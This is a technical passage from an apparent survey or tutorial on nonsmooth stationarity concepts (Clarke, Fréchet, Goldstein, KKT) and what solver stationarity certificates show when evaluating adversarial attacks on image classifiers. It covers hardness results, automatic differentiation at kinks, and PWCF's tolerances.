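For a smooth function, a small gradient indicates that a point is close to stationary. This test fails at a kink like the one in the earlier example, $|t|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 however close a search comes to the minimum. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, use the same function to explain why it is unclear when a gradient method should stop.

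A definition that works at kinks has to replace the single gradient with a set of slopes. Several definitions are in use, and a point can be stationary under one but not another. Below, $F$ is the function the solver minimises, which is the negative loss in the max-loss problem.

### Clarke and Fréchet stationarity

The Clarke subdifferential of $F$ at $x$ contains the limits of the gradients at points approaching $x$, and all weighted averages of these limits:

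$$\partial F(x) = \operatorname{conv}\big\{ \lim \nabla F(x_k) \; : \; x_k \to x, \; \nabla F(x_k) \text{ exists} \big\}.$$

The symbol conv stands for the convex hull, the set of all such averages. A point is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero. For $|t|$ at $t = 0$, the nearby gradients are −1 and 1, so the set is the interval [−1, 1] and the point is stationary. At $t = 0.001$ the set is {1}, so the point is not stationary even though it is very close to the minimum.

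The Fréchet subdifferential contains the slopes $s$ that satisfy

$$s \cdot u \le F'(x; u) \quad \text{for every direction } u,$$

where $F'(x; u)$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as one leaves $x$ in the direction $u$. A point is Fréchet stationary if this set contains zero, which means that $F$ does not fall at a positive rate in any direction. For $|t|$ at zero, the set is again [−1, 1]. For $-|t|$ the two definitions come apart. The function falls at rate 1 on both sides of zero, so a slope $s$ would have to be at most −1 and at least 1. No number is both, so the Fréchet subdifferential is empty and zero is not Fréchet stationary. The Clarke subdifferential is still [−1, 1], so zero is Clarke stationary, although it is the highest point of a function that the solver is trying to minimise.

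Only the Fréchet version requires that no small move improve the objective to first order. The difference matters for the margin loss wherever two wrong classes tie. Suppose their scores minus the true-class score are $-0.6 + t$ and $-0.6 - t$. The margin loss is then $-0.6 + |t|$, and $F = 0.6 - |t|$. The point $t = 0$ is Clarke stationary, even though an attacker can raise the loss by moving in either direction. An attack is unlikely to stay there, because after the slightest displacement its steps lead away from the tie. But a test of Clarke stationarity alone would accept the point.

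If a network consists of linear layers, ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), its margin loss is piecewise affine in the image, with one linear formula in each region. Tian and So (2025) explain in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* that the Fréchet stationary points of such a function are exactly its local minima. Passing a reliable Fréchet test for $F$ would therefore prove that no nearby image has a higher loss.

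### Adding the constraints

At the edge of the feasible set, the slopes of $F$ need not include zero. They only need to be cancelled by a vector that points out of the set. For a convex set, such as a budget or the range of valid images, the normal cone $N(x)$ consists of the vectors $v$ with $v \cdot (z - x) \le 0$ for every feasible $z$. The condition for stationarity is

$$0 \in \partial F(x) + N(x).$$

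In the interior, the normal cone contains only zero, so the condition is the same as without constraints. In the earlier one-pixel example, $F = -3t$ and the change $t$ can be at most 0.1. At $t = 0.1$, the normal cone contains all numbers from zero upwards, including 3, which cancels the slope of −3, so the point is stationary.

A solver works with constraint functions $c_i \le 0$ and not with the feasible set itself. The usual condition, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker (KKT), asks for non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ such that

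$$0 \in \partial F(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i \, \partial c_i(x), \qquad \lambda_i c_i(x) = 0.$$

The weaker Fritz John condition also puts a weight on $\partial F(x)$, and this weight may be zero as long as some other weight is not. Grimmer and Jia (2023), in *Goldstein Stationarity in Lipschitz Constrained Optimization*, recall that every minimiser satisfies the Fritz John condition. Guaranteeing the KKT condition also requires a constraint qualification, namely that zero is not among the slopes of the largest active constraint.

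Constraint folding always violates this qualification. A folded constraint is zero at every feasible point and positive everywhere else, so every feasible point minimises it and has zero among its slopes. For the single pixel, the folded upper limit $\max(t - 0.1, 0)$ has the slopes {0} at $t = 0.05$ and [0, 1] at $t = 0.1$. The Fritz John condition then holds at every feasible point, with a weight of 0 on the objective and 1 on the constraint. The KKT condition still distinguishes the two points, because it fails at 0.05, where it would require $-3 + \lambda \cdot 0 = 0$, and holds at 0.1 with a weight of 3. Once the constraints are folded, a theorem that guarantees only a Fritz John point therefore guarantees nothing beyond feasibility. Grimmer and Jia also combine their constraints into one, but they avoid this problem by taking the plain maximum and keeping its negative values.

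### Goldstein stationarity

Even a very good approximate solution fails the Clarke test if it is not exactly on the kink. Goldstein stationarity, which goes back to a 1977 method by Goldstein, tolerates small distances by using all the slopes within a radius δ. A point $x$ is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if

$$\operatorname{dist}\Big(0, \; \operatorname{conv} \bigcup_{\|y - x\| \le \delta} \partial F(y) \Big) \le \varepsilon.$$

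Here ε is a tolerance for the length of the averaged slope, not the perturbation budget. For $|t|$ with δ = 0.1, the point 0.05 passes for any ε, because slopes of −1 and 1 both occur within 0.1 of it. All slopes within 0.1 of the point 0.3 are 1, so it passes only if ε is at least 1.

The shortest vector in this set is also useful for descent. If it is not short, a step of length δ in the opposite direction lowers the objective by at least δ times the vector's length. At $t = 0.3$, the shortest vector is 1, and moving 0.1 to the left lowers $|t|$ by 0.1. However, Ding and Yuan (2026) point out in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* that nearby slopes can average to almost zero even when none of them is small. With several variables, a Goldstein stationary point therefore need not be near a Clarke stationary one.

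With constraints, a definition of stationarity must also specify where to take the normal vectors. *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (Ding and Yuan, 2026) compares three measures. The paper's own definition uses the normal vectors at all feasible points within δ of the current point. The second uses only those at the current point. The third takes a projected step of fixed size γ, similar to a PGD step, and uses the ratio of the distance moved to γ. The table gives the three values for the single pixel, with δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.01.

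| Pixel change $t$ | Normals within δ | Normals at the point | Projected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $t = 0.09$, the edge is within the radius, so the first definition counts the point as stationary, while the second gives the same value as in the middle of the range. Ding and Yuan show that a small value under their definition does not imply a small value under either of the others, or vice versa. Two evaluators who both report "Goldstein stationarity" under constraints may therefore be reporting different quantities.

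Like Goldstein's, PyGRANSO's stationarity measure searches for a short combination of nearby gradients. But the solver has only the gradients from a few recent iterates, while the Goldstein set contains every slope in the neighbourhood. If the last iterates for $|t|$ were 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002, all the stored gradients would be 1 and so would their average, although the last iterate is Goldstein stationary for δ = 0.01. The solver can therefore miss a cancellation, but any cancellation it finds among gradients from within the radius is real, because the Goldstein set contains every average of those gradients.

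Two scale factors weaken this guarantee. The weights on the objective's gradients add up to μ, the weight on the objective in the penalty function, so the measure can be small merely because μ is. The solver also multiplies the combination by the inverse of its curvature estimate. With the estimate of 200 from the earlier step across the kink of $|t|$, and μ = 1, a single gradient of 1 gives a measure of 1/200 = 0.005, which is below PWCF's tolerance of 0.01 even though no gradients have cancelled. *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions* (Asl and Overton, 2020) reports that the ratio between the largest and smallest estimated curvature often reaches $10^{16}$ before the method breaks down. The solver's measure is therefore more like the length of the next step it would take than a Goldstein distance.

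### Why the slopes of the parts do not add up

For smooth functions, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and software can compute the gradient of a large network from those of its parts. This rule does not hold for Clarke subdifferentials. For example, the function $|t| - |t|$ is zero everywhere, so its subdifferential at zero is {0}. Each part has the subdifferential [−1, 1] at zero, and subtracting one interval from the other gives [−2, 2]. The calculation treats the two slopes as independent, but they always change together.

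In general, the true set is contained in the sum of the sets for the parts and may be much smaller. The excess can turn an ordinary point into an apparently stationary one. A network with two ReLU units can compute

$$\max(t, 0) - \max(-t, 0) = t,$$

which has slope 1 everywhere and no stationary point. At zero, each of the two terms has the subdifferential [0, 1]. Their sum is [0, 2], which contains zero, so a test that adds up the parts would wrongly accept the point.

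The 2025 paper by Tian and So examines a test of this kind for piecewise affine functions. Any such function equals $h - g$ for some convex $h$ and $g$, and the sum rule holds within each convex part. The test computes the shortest vector in $\partial h(x) - \partial g(x)$, which is an easy quadratic problem, and accepts the point if this vector is short enough. It never rejects a stationary point, because the true subdifferential lies inside $\partial h(x) - \partial g(x)$, but it can accept a point that isn't stationary if the sum rule fails for $h - g$. Tian and So found the exact condition under which the rule holds, but checking it can take exponential time. A stronger condition, which they call transversality, also guarantees the rule and is easy to check.

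### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

PyTorch and similar packages assign one derivative to each elementary function at its kink and then apply the ordinary rules of calculus, instead of computing sets of slopes. If two functions tie for a maximum, the software returns the gradient of one of them. Asl and Overton add that rounding errors make it difficult to tell whether there is a tie.

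Let $a$ be the derivative that the software assigns to ReLU at zero. No choice of $a$ is right for both of the following functions at $t = 0$.

| Function | True derivative | Computed derivative | $a = 0$ | $a = 1/2$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(t,0) - \max(-t,0)$ | 1 | $2a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $\max(t,0) - \max(\max(t,0),0)$ | 0 | $a - a^2$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

PyTorch uses $a = 0$, so it returns a gradient of zero for the first function, which equals $t$ and whose true gradient is 1. A PGD attack that started exactly there would not move. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) calls such points artificial critical points and shows that the usual methods avoid them with probability one.

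*Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) explains why these errors rarely cause trouble. It introduced conservative fields, a kind of generalised derivative that describes the gradients backpropagation computes in neural networks. The values of a conservative field may be wrong at individual points, but along any path they must give the function's correct rate of change at almost every moment. If a path crosses $t = 0$, the wrong value there applies only for an instant and doesn't affect the total change. If the path stays at zero, its speed is zero, so the value there doesn't matter. Bolte and Pauwels used these fields to prove a convergence result for stochastic gradient methods as people run them in practice. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) instead restricts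 the class of programs for which automatic methods should give correct subgradients.

Starting from a random point remedies this for attacks. Starting from the original image is riskier because the image may put units exactly at their kinks. If the image has a patch of black pixels, for example, every first-layer unit that is connected only to that patch and has no constant term is at its kink, because its input is exactly zero.

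### How hard it is to test a given point

With a smooth network, one gradient computation is enough to test whether a point is stationary. For piecewise affine functions, even an approximate test is hard. Tian and So proved in 2025 that, for any fixed tolerance ε below 1/2, it is NP-hard to decide whether the Clarke subdifferential at a given point comes within ε of zero. They also proved that the same decision for the Fréchet subdifferential is co-NP-hard for every fixed ε. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can answer either question in polynomial time in every case.

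Their proof starts from a puzzle about signs. One is given $m$ vectors $y_i$ whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and has to decide whether some choice of signs makes $\pm y_1 \pm y_2 \dots \pm y_m$ have an ℓ1 length of at least α. There are $2^m$ choices of signs, and the puzzle is NP-hard. Let $r = \alpha - 1$ and define

$$G(u) = \min\Big\{0, \; r\|u\|_\infty - \sum_i |u \cdot y_i| \Big\}.$$

If no choice of signs reaches α, then $G$ is zero everywhere and the origin is a local minimum. If some choice does, $G$ falls as one leaves the origin in a suitable direction. The answer to the Fréchet test at the origin therefore reveals the answer to the puzzle. For the Clarke test, Tian and So use

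$$F(u) = \frac{u_1}{2} + \max\Big\{ G(u), \; -\frac{|u_1|}{2} \Big\}.$$

If $G$ is zero everywhere, then $F = u_1/2$, whose gradient has length 1/2, so the origin is not stationary. If $G$ falls somewhere, $F$ has a flat region that reaches the origin. The gradient is zero in this region, so the origin is Clarke stationary.

Every signed sum of the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) has an ℓ1 length of 2. For α = 3, $G$ is zero and $F = u_1/2$. For α = 2, $G = -\|u\|_\infty$ and $F = \min(u_1, 0)$, which is flat wherever $u_1$ is positive. Two vectors are easy to check by hand, but each additional vector doubles the number of signed sums. The theorem's limit of 1/2 is the slope of the non-stationary function in this example, $u_1/2$, and rescaling $F$ would change it.

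One can prove that a point is Clarke stationary by listing a few regions whose slopes average to zero, and that a point is not Fréchet stationary by giving one direction of descent. Both proofs are short, but they are hard to find because exponentially many regions can meet at one point.

*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) analyzes how the difficulty of testing depends on the number of variables $d$. If the function is given explicitly as a maximum of minima of linear functions, with a description of length $s$, an algorithm can decide both tests in time $s^{O(d)}$. This is polynomial in $s$ for fixed $d$, but the exponent grows with $d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, and even with ten variables, a description of length 1,000 would take $10^{30}$ steps if the exponent were exactly $d$.

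Ye also proved that both tests are W[1]-hard in the number of variables $d$, which is strong evidence that $d$ cannot be removed from the exponent of $s$. A more precise bound, that no deterministic algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than $d$, relies on a hypothesis about finding $k$ mutually connected points in a graph. Similar results have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Ye reports that it was refuted in 2026 and that this does not disprove the graph hypothesis.

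### Weights or pixels

The theorems about piecewise affine functions hold whatever the variables represent. When Tian and So and Ye apply them to neural networks, the variables are the weights. Both papers show that it is hard to test whether given weights are a stationary point of the training loss of a shallow convolutional network with ReLU units and max-pooling. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image, so these corollaries do not apply to it directly.

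The general theorems apply to ReLU networks because a network of moderate size can compute the function $F$ in the proof, which uses only linear functions, absolute values, maxima and minima. One can therefore build a two-class network whose true-class score exceeds the other score by exactly $F(u)$, where $u$ is the change to the image. The negative margin loss is then $F$, and testing whether the unperturbed image is stationary is as hard as solving the puzzle. But someone has to choose the network's weights specifically to compute $F$.

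Tian and So's positive results from 2023 also concern weights. They found an easy-to-check condition that is necessary and sufficient for the chain rule to give the exact subdifferential of a two-layer ReLU network's training loss. They also designed a test for points close to a kink but not on it. The algorithm identifies which units would be exactly at their kinks at the nearby stationary point, moves to a point where they are, and tests there. It makes no errors if the original point is close enough to a stationary one and a regularity condition holds, but in practice one does not know in advance how close the point must be.

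The transversality condition from the 2025 paper makes it possible to do something similar for images. In a two-layer network with two classes, the margin is a weighted sum of ReLU units $\max(w_k \cdot x + b_k, 0)$, plus a constant. Let $h$ contain the units with positive output weights and $g$ those with negative ones, using the absolute values of the weights in both. Transversality depends only on the units exactly at their kinks. It holds if no non-zero vector is both a linear combination of the $w_k$ of those units in $h$ and a linear combination of the $w_k$ of those in $g$. Linear independence of the weight vectors of all the units at their kinks is enough to guarantee this. When transversality holds, the easy shortest-vector test gives the right answer. The network $\max(t,0) - \max(-t,0)$ fails the condition at $t = 0$ because its two weights, 1 and −1, lie on the same line.

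For deeper networks, Tian and So cite work by Griewank and Walther on functions built by composing smooth functions and absolute values. These include ReLU networks because $\max(t, 0) = (t + |t|)/2$. If the kinks at a point satisfy a linear independence condition, one can efficiently check whether any direction lowers the function to first order.

### Whether a method can find a stationary point

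Finding a stationary point is a separate problem from testing whether a given point is stationary. BFGS-SQP has no proof of convergence. Even for BFGS without constraints, Asl and Overton list proofs for only a few special cases, including $|t|$ and the ℓ2 norm. As far as they knew in 2020, nobody had proved that BFGS converges on $|x_1| + x_2^2$.

Gradient sampling has convergence guarantees that BFGS lacks. At each iteration, it draws random points from a small ball around the current point, computes the gradients there and finds the shortest vector in their convex hull. If this vector is long, the method steps in the opposite direction. If it is short, the method shrinks the ball. The survey *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2018) gives the main theorem for unconstrained problems. Under mild conditions, with probability one, either the objective decreases without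 limit or every point around which the iterates accumulate is Clarke stationary. The method needs at least $n + 1$ gradients per iteration. SQP-GS, an alternative to BFGS-SQP that takes more computation, extends the method to constrained problems, and Grimmer and Jia note that its convergence guarantee does not include a rate.

An evaluator cannot work out how long to run a method from a guarantee that holds only in the limit. For piecewise affine functions, the subgradient method, which takes steps of preset sizes along slopes of the function, approaches Clarke stationary points under mild conditions. But Tian and So cite an earlier result that, for any iteration limit and any choice of step sizes, there is a function of only two variables on which the method has not come close to a stationary point when it reaches the limit.

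Randomised methods do have a finite bound for the Goldstein version. With any chosen probability below one, they find a (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary point in about $1/(\delta \varepsilon^3)$ gradient computations, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound does not depend on the dimension, so it is the same for large and small images, but it is still $10^8$ for δ = ε = 0.01. Grimmer and Jia extended bounds of this kind to problems with constraints. Their method needs a feasible starting point, which is the original image in the max-loss problem but must be an adversarial example in the min-radius problem. The method reaches an approximate KKT point if a version of the constraint qualification holds, and otherwise only an approximate Fritz John point, so the KKT guarantee does not extend to folded constraints.

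For deterministic methods, Ding and Yuan proved that no comparable bound exists. Suppose that the slopes have length at most 1, the objective can fall by at most 1 from its starting value, δ = 1/2 and ε = 1/8. Any deterministic method then needs at least about

$$\Big(\frac{7}{2}\Big)^{(d-2)/2}$$

evaluations on some function. For 3,072 variables this is about $10^{835}$. A search that uses only function values always succeeds within $1 + 33^{d+1}$ evaluations, so the growth with $d$ really is exponential. The difficulty disappears when the requirement is loose enough. If ε is above about 71% of the largest possible slope, a deterministic method succeeds in a number of steps that does not depend on $d$.

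Their second paper extends the exponential bound to feasible sets such as balls and boxes. The bound does not carry over automatically, because a constraint can make a point stationary. If $F = t$ and the constraint is $t \ge 0$, the point $t = 0$ is stationary although the slope of $F$ is 1. The proof therefore constructs functions that have their global minimum in the interior and slopes that the constraint's normal vectors cannot cancel. The valid images within an ℓ∞ budget form a box, so the theorem covers the feasible set of the most common attack problem.

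Randomness helps so much because the lower-bound proofs depend on predicting where a deterministic method will look next. In these proofs, an imaginary opponent answers each evaluation as unhelpfully as possible, then completes the function in a way that fits all the answers. PWCF and PGD choose their starting points at random, so the bound does not directly apply to them. For each starting point, some function defeats the rest of the run, but that function may differ between starting points. Random starts also do not give PWCF and PGD the guarantee that holds for methods that sample at random throughout the run.

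### Worst cases and trained networks

One can object that all these results concern functions designed to be difficult, and that trained networks may be much easier. This objection is strong against the lower bounds on search, because the hard function may depend on the method, whereas a network's weights are fixed before anyone attacks it. The bounds also assume that the method uses only the function's behaviour near the points it evaluates. An evaluator with the weights can do more, as the exact calculations by Tjeng and colleagues showed.

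The reply is also plausible for testing, because the hard examples need many kinks that meet at one point and interact in a special way. If the weight vectors of the units at their kinks have no special alignment (are in general position), they are linearly independent as long as they do not outnumber the pixel values. However, one cannot infer this from typical images, where hardly any unit is exactly at its kink, because the minima of functions with kinks are usually on the kinks. A successful search therefore moves the image to places where many kinks meet. Convolutional layers also apply the same weights at many positions, which makes special alignments more likely than they would be with independent weights.

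Experience with BFGS supports the reply only up to a certain size. Asl and Overton found full BFGS consistently reliable on problems with kinks, but describe its record as one on small and medium-sized problems. It stores a matrix with $n^2$ entries, about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 23 billion, or some 180 gigabytes in double precision. For images of this size, a solver would normally use limited-memory BFGS, which keeps only a few recent steps, and this version often broke down in Asl and Overton's experiments with a poor approximation to the solution. In one theorem, they show that its simplest scaled form fails on

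$$a|x_1| + x_2 + \dots + x_n \quad \text{for } a \ge 2\sqrt{n-1},$$

from any starting point with $x_1 \neq 0$, if it uses a common line search. The function decreases without limit, but the values that the method reaches do not. For 3,072 variables, $a = 111$ is large enough. No elaborate construction is needed here, only one steep kink among many gentle slopes.

Asl and Overton recommend applying the limited-memory method to a smooth approximation of a large problem. For a neural network, an evaluator could round off the corners of the ReLU units during the search, then check the resulting image on the original network. The attack succeeds if the original network misclassifies the image. However, a stationarity measure for the smoothed network would not apply to the original.

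None of these theoretical papers measures how often the difficult configurations occur in trained image classifiers. An evaluator could measure this at the solutions a solver returns by counting the units whose inputs are close to zero and checking whether the gradients of those inputs with respect to the image are linearly independent. If the gradients are usually independent, the efficient tests would apply to most images and the hardness theorems would matter little in practice.

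## What passing the stationarity and feasibility tests shows

If a solver's stationarity measure and constraint violation are both accurate and below their tolerances, the evaluator's conclusion depends on whether the attack fooled the network. The max-loss problem has four possible outcomes.

| | Both tests passed | At least one test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong on the returned image | Successful attack | Successful if the image is feasible; otherwise repair or discard it |
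| Network right on the returned image | The search finished, but perhaps in the wrong place | The search did not finish |

A feasible image that the network misclassifies is a successful attack even if it fails the stationarity test, as an image with a margin of 0.004 might. PWCF clips its margin loss at 0.01, and successful attacks often reach this cap. Any feasible image that does is a global maximum of the clipped problem. It also passes the stationarity test automatically, because the clipped loss has zero gradient above 0.01. Passing in this case doesn't show how much further the unclipped margin could rise.

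If the attack fails and both tests pass, the result applies only near the point where the attack stopped, and a larger move from there might still cause a mistake. More iterations from the same starting point are unlikely to help, so the evaluator should try new starting points, another loss or another attack.

When both the attack and a test fail, the remedy depends on which test failed. Running the solver for longer may help if the stationarity measure is too large. If the constraint violation is too large, the solver may still be giving the objective too much weight. Curtis and colleagues warn that BFGS, applied to a penalty function with too high a fixed $\mu$, typically converges to an infeasible stationary point, if it converges at all. PWCF's steering rule should lower $\mu$ in this situation, but it makes only a limited number of attempts per iteration.

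In the max-loss problem, the solver certificate therefore adds information only about inputs on which the attack failed. These made up 68.2% of the images (the robust accuracy) in the CIFAR-10 test of PWCF with the margin loss. Even for these images, the certificate describes only one of the ten random starts, because PWCF abandons the other nine after the first stage.

In the min-radius problem, by contrast, every feasible solution is an adversarial example, but a closer one may exist. Suppose a network changes its prediction when a single pixel falls by 0.02 or rises by 0.05. A search that starts on the upper side can end at 0.05, where any small move either increases the distance or restores the correct prediction. This solution passes both tests, although its radius is two and a half times the true one. The stationarity test is useful here for every correctly classified input because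 a failure suggests that the radius could still shrink, but a solution that passes still gives only an upper bound on the true radius.

### A stationary point with the lowest possible loss

Liang and colleagues give an example in which a stationary point is useless:

$$\max_{-1 \le x' \le 1} \; \max(x', 0)^2.$$

The maximum is 1, at $x' = 1$. The derivative is $2\max(x', 0)$, which is zero at $x' = 0$, so that point is stationary even though the loss there is zero, its lowest possible value. The function has a continuous derivative, so this is not caused by a kink.

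Every point from −1 to 0 is stationary, so a solver that starts anywhere in this half of the range passes both tests immediately and stops without moving. If an input counted as misclassified when the loss exceeded 0.5, the evaluator would record a failed attack with a perfect certificate, even though $x' = 1$ is an adversarial example.

Random restarts solve this problem, because ten uniformly random starts have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all landing in the flat half. Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If only 1% of them do, ten random starts all fail to find one about 90% of the time.

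Liang and colleagues use the example to explain a danger in adversarial training. A weight $\theta$ multiplies $x'$, and training should lower the worst-case loss. At $\theta = 1$, the correct maximiser $x' = 1$ gives a gradient of 2 with respect to $\theta$, so training reduces the weight, but the stationary point $x' = 0$ gives a gradient of zero, so training stops.

SQP-GS, the slower alternative to BFGS-SQP, has a proof of convergence but could also end at $x' = 0$. Curtis and Overton (2009) prove in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Constrained Optimization* that it converges to stationary points with probability one, which does not exclude that point.

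Even finding the global maximum of the cross-entropy loss would not show whether an adversarial example exists, so the margin loss is the better choice for interpreting the certificate of a failed attack.

### What a violation tolerance of 0.01 permits

PWCF accepts a solution as feasible if its total constraint violation is below 0.01. For an ℓ∞ budget, the distance part of the violation is the Euclidean norm of the excesses, the amounts by which changes to individual values go over the budget. The tolerance therefore limits the combined size of the excesses, not each one separately. The table shows how far a CIFAR-10 image can exceed a budget of 0.03 before the violation reaches 0.01, if all its values stay between 0 and 1.

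| Values over the budget | Excess of each | Excess as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 3.3% |
| All 3,072 | 0.00018 | 0.6% |

The last row comes from $0.01/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.00018$. One colour value can change by almost 0.04 instead of 0.03, or about 10 brightness steps instead of 8. The same tolerance is much stricter for the other usual budgets, allowing an excess of 2% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and less than 0.1% for an ℓ1 budget of 12.

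Other solvers measure the violation differently. IPOPT limits the largest single violation, by default to 0.0001, according to the AIMMS manual page *Constraint violation tolerance*. With one constraint per value, all the values could exceed the budget by up to that amount at once. PWCF's tolerance is about 100 times looser when a single value exceeds the budget, but only 1.8 times looser when the excess is spread evenly over the image.

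In the min-radius problem, the tolerance also applies to the requirement that the network make a mistake. A solution can pass with a margin of −0.009, so the network still classifies it correctly. The reported ℓ∞ radius can also be too small, because PWCF stores the radius as a separate unknown $t$. If $t$ is 0.025 and one input value changes by nearly 0.01 more than that, the actual distance is almost 0.035. In ℓ1, the reported sum can be below the true distance by up to $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. Without a correction, the reported radius may not be an upper bound on the true radius.

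### Repairing or discarding a solution

For an ℓ∞ budget, the evaluator clips each pixel value to the range that the budget and the valid-image constraint allow, then runs the network on the clipped image. If the network still makes a mistake, the attack counts. For ℓ2 and ℓ1, the evaluator can clip the image to the valid range and then shrink the whole change until it fits the budget, which always gives a feasible image. Exact projection also works and never moves the image further than clipping and shrinking does.

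Nothing in PWCF pushes the margin beyond 0.01, so the repair might often undo the attack. In ℓ∞, clipping moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most the total violation, so by less than 0.01. To first order, this lowers the margin by less than 0.01 times the length of the margin's gradient, so an attack with a margin of 0.01 survives the repair if that length is at most 1.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size, and an input's margin rises from −0.6 to 0 at an ℓ∞ distance of exactly 0.03. The absolute values of the weights must sum to 20, so the gradient has length $20/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.36$. The repair then reduces the margin by at most 0.0036, and the attack still succeeds. If the same classifier's scores were ten times as large, the gradient would have length 3.6 and the repair could restore the correct prediction.

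If it does, the evaluator can run the solver again from the repaired image with a smaller violation tolerance, or with a budget slightly below 0.03. If that run finds no feasible adversarial example, the attack on that image has failed. In their tests with a perceptual distance, Liang and colleagues similarly count only feasible successes, and they report the share of solutions that violate the constraint.

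For the min-radius problem, the evaluator first clips the image to the valid range and checks the prediction. If the network still classifies the image correctly, enlarging the change by a few percent may be enough to cause an error. The reported radius should be the distance between the original image and the final adversarial image, not the solver's $t$.

### How folding changes the certificate

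At a strictly feasible point, every inequality constraint has $c_i < 0$. The usual budget and image constraints have many such points, but a folded constraint has none because its value is never negative. The consequences below follow from the formulas, not from experiments.

For the single pixel with loss $3t$ and budget 0.1, the multiplier of the original constraint at the solution is 3, so raising the budget by 0.01 would raise the maximum loss by 0.03. The folded constraint has slopes from 0 to 1 at that solution, so every multiplier of 3 or more satisfies the KKT condition. An evaluator therefore cannot use the solver's constraint weights to measure how sensitive the loss is to the budget.

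The penalty function does better. For an ℓ∞ budget, no infeasible image can minimise it if $\mu L < 1$, where $L$ is the greatest slope of the loss. This is because the total folded violation is at least the straight-line distance from the image to the feasible set. Moving an infeasible image to the nearest feasible one therefore reduces the violation by at least this distance, and raises the objective term by at most $\mu L$ times the distance. Such a penalty is called exact, because it gives a feasible solution at a positive $\mu$ without shrinking $\mu$ towards zero. In the one-pixel example, $L = 3$, which gives the threshold of 1/3 found earlier.

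This depends on PWCF folding with the unsquared ℓ2 norm. Liang and colleagues' general rule for folding functions also permits the squared norm, which is zero for the same images. With the squared norm, the penalty function for the single pixel would be $-3\mu t + \max(t - 0.1, 0)^2$, with its minimum at $t = 0.1 + 1.5\mu$. That point is outside the budget for every positive $\mu$, and no multiplier would satisfy the KKT condition at the true solution.

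Folding also affects the stationarity measure. With $\mu = 0.25$, the measure at $t = 0.05$ was 0.05 under the original constraint. The folded constraint has no gradient there, so the measure is 0.75 and stays at 0.75 as the search approaches the edge of the budget from inside. It drops only when the solver has stored a gradient from outside it that can cancel the gradient of the loss.

For an image, the stored constraint gradients have to cancel the loss gradient in every pixel value that is at its limit. The solver may need many iterations to collect suitable gradients, even if the image has almost stopped changing. A large stationarity measure after a failed attack may therefore be harmless, but it may also mean that the loss is still rising, which is more worrying.

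### Why the stationarity number depends on scale

In the stationarity measure, the weights on the objective's gradients add up to $\mu$. The table gives the measure for the single pixel with the folded constraint and a curvature estimate of 1. At the edge, we assume the solver has stored one constraint gradient from just outside the budget.

| μ | At $t = 0.05$, not stationary | At $t = 0.1$, the solution |
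|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, only the middle row gives the right answer for both points. At $\mu = 1$, the test rejects the true solution because cancelling the loss gradient requires a constraint weight of 3, but the solver allows at most 1 per stored gradient. At $\mu = 0.001$, the test wrongly accepts a point in the middle of the range.

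The same thing can happen with an image. If the loss gradient has length 0.36, as in the linear example with 3,072 weights, and the steering rule halves $\mu$ six times from 1, the measure falls to about 0.006. The test then passes at any point inside the budget, even if the gradients don't cancel.

The curvature estimate $H$ partly corrects for this. It describes the whole penalty function, so it tends to shrink with $\mu$ where the curvature comes from the loss, and multiplying by its inverse offsets the small weight. But each BFGS update changes the estimate in at most two directions. After 400 iterations on a CIFAR-10 image, at least 2,272 of the 3,072 directions still have their initial curvature, and in those directions the measure remains proportional to $\mu$.

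The stationarity measure also depends on how the problem is scaled. Multiplying all class scores by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the margin's gradient ten times as long. PWCF's rescaling of the ℓ∞ radius multiplies that objective by about 55 for CIFAR-10. A stationarity measure of 0.005 can therefore mean different things for different networks, distances or even the two problems for one image. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang and colleagues write that users typically don't need to tune the tolerances. That may hold for the networks they tested, but the formula gives no reason to expect it for a network with very different scores.

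According to COIN-OR, the open-source project that publishes IPOPT, the solver terminates successfully only if a scaled error is small and several absolute errors are below their own tolerances. Using both tests guards against the effects of scaling. An evaluator who uses PWCF with an ℓ∞ budget can add a similar check with FOSC, corrected for the valid-image constraint. The corrected value is the most a linear loss could still rise. Dividing it by the size of the negative margin gives a ratio that does not depend on $\mu$ or on the scale of the scores. If the margin is −0.5 and the FOSC value is 0.02, the ratio is 0.04, so the linear model predicts that the loss can rise by only 4% of the amount needed for a mistake. If the ratio is above 1, the attack clearly stopped too early. Like any gradient-based check, this one is unreliable near kinks and under gradient masking.

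The stationarity measure also depends on how far apart the points are at which the stored gradients were computed. The algorithm in *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* stops only when both the length of the averaged gradient and the radius of the sampled region are below their tolerances. PyGRANSO also limits this distance, by discarding its stored gradients after a large step, and the user needs to know the threshold for a large step to judge how local the result is.

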